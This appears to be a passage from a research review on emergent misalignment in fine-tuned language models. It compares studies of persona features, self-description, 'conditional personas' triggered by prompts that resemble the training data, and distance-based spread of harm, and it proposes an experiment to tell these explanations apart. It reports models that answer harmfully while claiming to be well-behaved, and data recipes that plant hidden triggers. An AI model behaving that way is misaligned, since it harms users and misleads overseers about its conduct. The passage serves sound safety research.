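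The strongest test is to block the character during training. Nadaf ran the same replies through an untouched Qwen model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful, and used the differences in activations to locate a small "persona subspace". Removing this subspace from the activations throughout the harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad behaviour it was being trained on. That left no bad behaviour to spread, so the experiment can't show that the character is what spreads it.

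### Models that act badly and describe themselves as good

If harmful training replaced the assistant with a villain, we might expect the model to describe itself differently too. Betley's GPT-4o model did rate its own alignment at only 40 out of 100. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), using Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, trained separately on six kinds of harmful data. They showed each model descriptions of a well-behaved and a badly behaved AI system and asked which one it resembled.

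The models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the badly behaved system in 96% to 100% of trials. The models trained on insecure code, legal advice or security advice chose the well-behaved one every time. Yet these three also gave harmful answers. Counting the worst of ten answers to each question, the insecure-code model was harmful on 65% of questions, the legal model on 92% and the security model on 97%. (Taking the worst of ten makes these figures look high. A model that gave a harmful answer 10% of the time would reach 65% this way.)

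The models also differed in which answers they recognised. Weckauff and colleagues showed the insecure-code model one of its own answers next to a substitute and asked which it would be more likely to give. It picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% when it was harmful. The model trained on financial advice picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time.

These results are evidence against the idea that every kind of harmful data brings out the same villainous character. They don't rule out a deceitful character, which would also claim to be good and disown its worst remarks. Weckauff and colleagues offer preliminary evidence for another explanation. In the models' activations, the direction that tracks harmful behaviour is almost unrelated to the one that tracks self-description. Training could therefore shift one and leave the other mostly unchanged,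 whereas we would expect a change of character to shift both.

### Do the characters themselves deteriorate?

Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful training damages a model's general ability to play distinct characters. They gave four large models 100 personas, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and had each persona answer 30 questions about morality ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5. They tested each model in its original form, after training on insecure code and after training on secure code.

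Training on insecure code made the personas' answers more extreme and less consistent. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after insecure code and to 48% after secure code. Costa and Vicente measure consistency as one divided by the typical variation between repeated answers. It fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code. Much of the damage therefore comes from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

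The models' scores on a general knowledge test did not fall detectably, so they had not simply become less capable. But "collapse" may be too strong. The average answers of different personas moved further apart after the harmful training, by about 70% on Costa and Vicente's measure, so the models still distinguished the characters, though more crudely. In Qwen3, the activations for different personas varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code. The difference from training on secure code was about 7 percentage points at the final layer but only half a point on average across all layers, and both figures come from a single training run.

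The questionnaires give one direct argument against a simple switch to a villainous character. When the original models were told to play toxic characters, they gave low ratings to caring and fairness. Most of the insecure-code models rated both highly when answering as themselves. Costa and Vicente note that a model could lose some of its ability to play characters and also move towards a darker one, so their results limit how much a switch can explain but don't rule it out.

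### Does harm spread to whatever resembles the training data?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, propose an explanation that doesn't involve a switch of character. They argue that harmful training affects a model's answer to a question more strongly when the question is closer to the training data. To measure closeness, they ran the test and training questions through the model before the harmful training and recorded its activations. The distance is 1 − cos(a, c), where a is the activation for a test question and c is the average activation for the training questions.

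One study trained six models on one or more of four harmful datasets, giving twelve model-dataset combinations, and tested them on 822 real user requests that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. The further a request was from the training data, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Before this training, the correlation was only −0.07, so the requests closest to the training data were not simply ones that already drew more harmful answers.

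The correlation of −0.73 is across groups of up to 20 requests with similar distances, not single requests. Averaging over a group cancels out most of the variation that distance doesn't explain. If the relation is a straight line and the remaining variation is random, a correlation of about −0.23 across individual requests would produce −0.73 across groups of 20. Distance would then predict well which kinds of request are risky, but account for only about 5% of the variation between individual answers. Li and colleagues also report the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, though many other layers gave similar results.

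Rewriting bad advice as computer code with the same content cut the share of misaligned answers by about half on average. This fits Vetter and colleagues' finding that villainous documents have an effect only if they look like an assistant's answers.

Li and colleagues tested whether training on insecure code simply switches on an evil persona. They compared four models trained on insecure code with the same models prompted to be evil, either by a system prompt or by eight examples of evil answers. If the persona explanation is right, they reasoned, the prompted models should show the same link with distance. The table gives the correlations, this time for 2,000 unfiltered requests.

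| Model | Trained on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the prompted models show no trend, but the near-zero average for the system prompt (−0.08) combines very different results. In Olmo, the instruction to be evil produced the same correlation as the training, and in Gemma it produced almost the opposite one. The comparison therefore shows that prompting and training often, but not always, differ.

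A deeper problem is that a system prompt is a poor stand-in for a character acquired through training. An instruction to be evil applies to every question in the conversation, whereas training might bring out the villain mainly on questions that resemble its examples. Dubiński and colleagues found a very similar pattern. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip. A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% normal chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when a prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. The researchers call these "conditional personas". If they are right, the character appears when a prompt is close to the training data, and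 it then determines what the model says.

### Where the studies really disagree

Several of these results look contradictory only because the researchers measured different things. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appears late, after a model has learned 93% of the task on average. Nadaf found a slight pull towards misaligned answers in the first training step. A small internal change can build up before it shows in a model's answers. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model's answers still looked harmless.

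Wang and colleagues also found that 35 training steps, each on four examples of secure code, almost completely removed the misalignment on ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained insecure-code models on up to 10,000 harmless chats and could still get misaligned answers with prompts that resembled code. Both results can be true, but the second weakens any argument that quick recovery proves the harmful character has gone.

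Studies disagree about whether different kinds of training data cause misalignment through a shared mechanism. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature in their GPT-4o models was more active after training on every kind of data that caused misalignment, including insecure code. Li and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from each trained Olmo model. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. The two groups used different models and methods, and nobody has applied both methods to one model.

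Distance also does not easily explain the results from some training data. Wang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers in mathematics and science caused broad misalignment, and *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a similar finding for maths problems with invalid solutions. These data are far in topic from questions about ruling the world. They may be closer in a model's activations, but Li and colleagues did not include such data.

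The evidence does not support the claim that harmful training gives a model the same villainous character in every situation. The weaker claim that such training draws on characters the model had already learned held up in a narrower form. Changing internal features linked to these characters can cause or remove harmful behaviour in several models, but the features vary with the model and the data. Whether the character or similarity to the training data determines how far the harm spreads has not been tested.

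### An experiment that could decide

A simple first step would be to repeat Li and colleagues' comparison with a steered model in place of a prompted one. This would mean adding the toxic persona feature to the original model and checking whether the harm falls with distance from the insecure code. If it falls as steeply as it does after training, the correlation with distance would no longer be evidence against a switch of character.

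The more decisive experiment would change the character while keeping the distance between the training data and the test questions nearly fixed. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same 6,000 pieces of bad medical advice, adding 200 short texts about the adviser to each set. One copy's texts would describe an adviser who knows the advice is wrong and enjoys the harm, and the other's would describe one who is well-meaning but badly informed. Since almost all the training data would be identical, the distance to any test question would be nearly the same for both copies. Two more copies, trained on the same descriptions with good medical advice, would show how much the descriptions alone affect the model's behaviour.

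If harm spreads by similarity alone, both copies should become harmful on the same questions and about equally. If the model infers a character, the first copy should be cruel even on questions unlike its training data, such as what to do with unlimited power, while the second should mostly give wrong answers. An intermediate result is also possible, in which harm declines in both copies as questions become less like the training data, but the malicious copy is more harmful to begin with and stays harmful on a wider range of questions. That would fit the conditional personas, and the gap between the two copies would measure how much the character adds.
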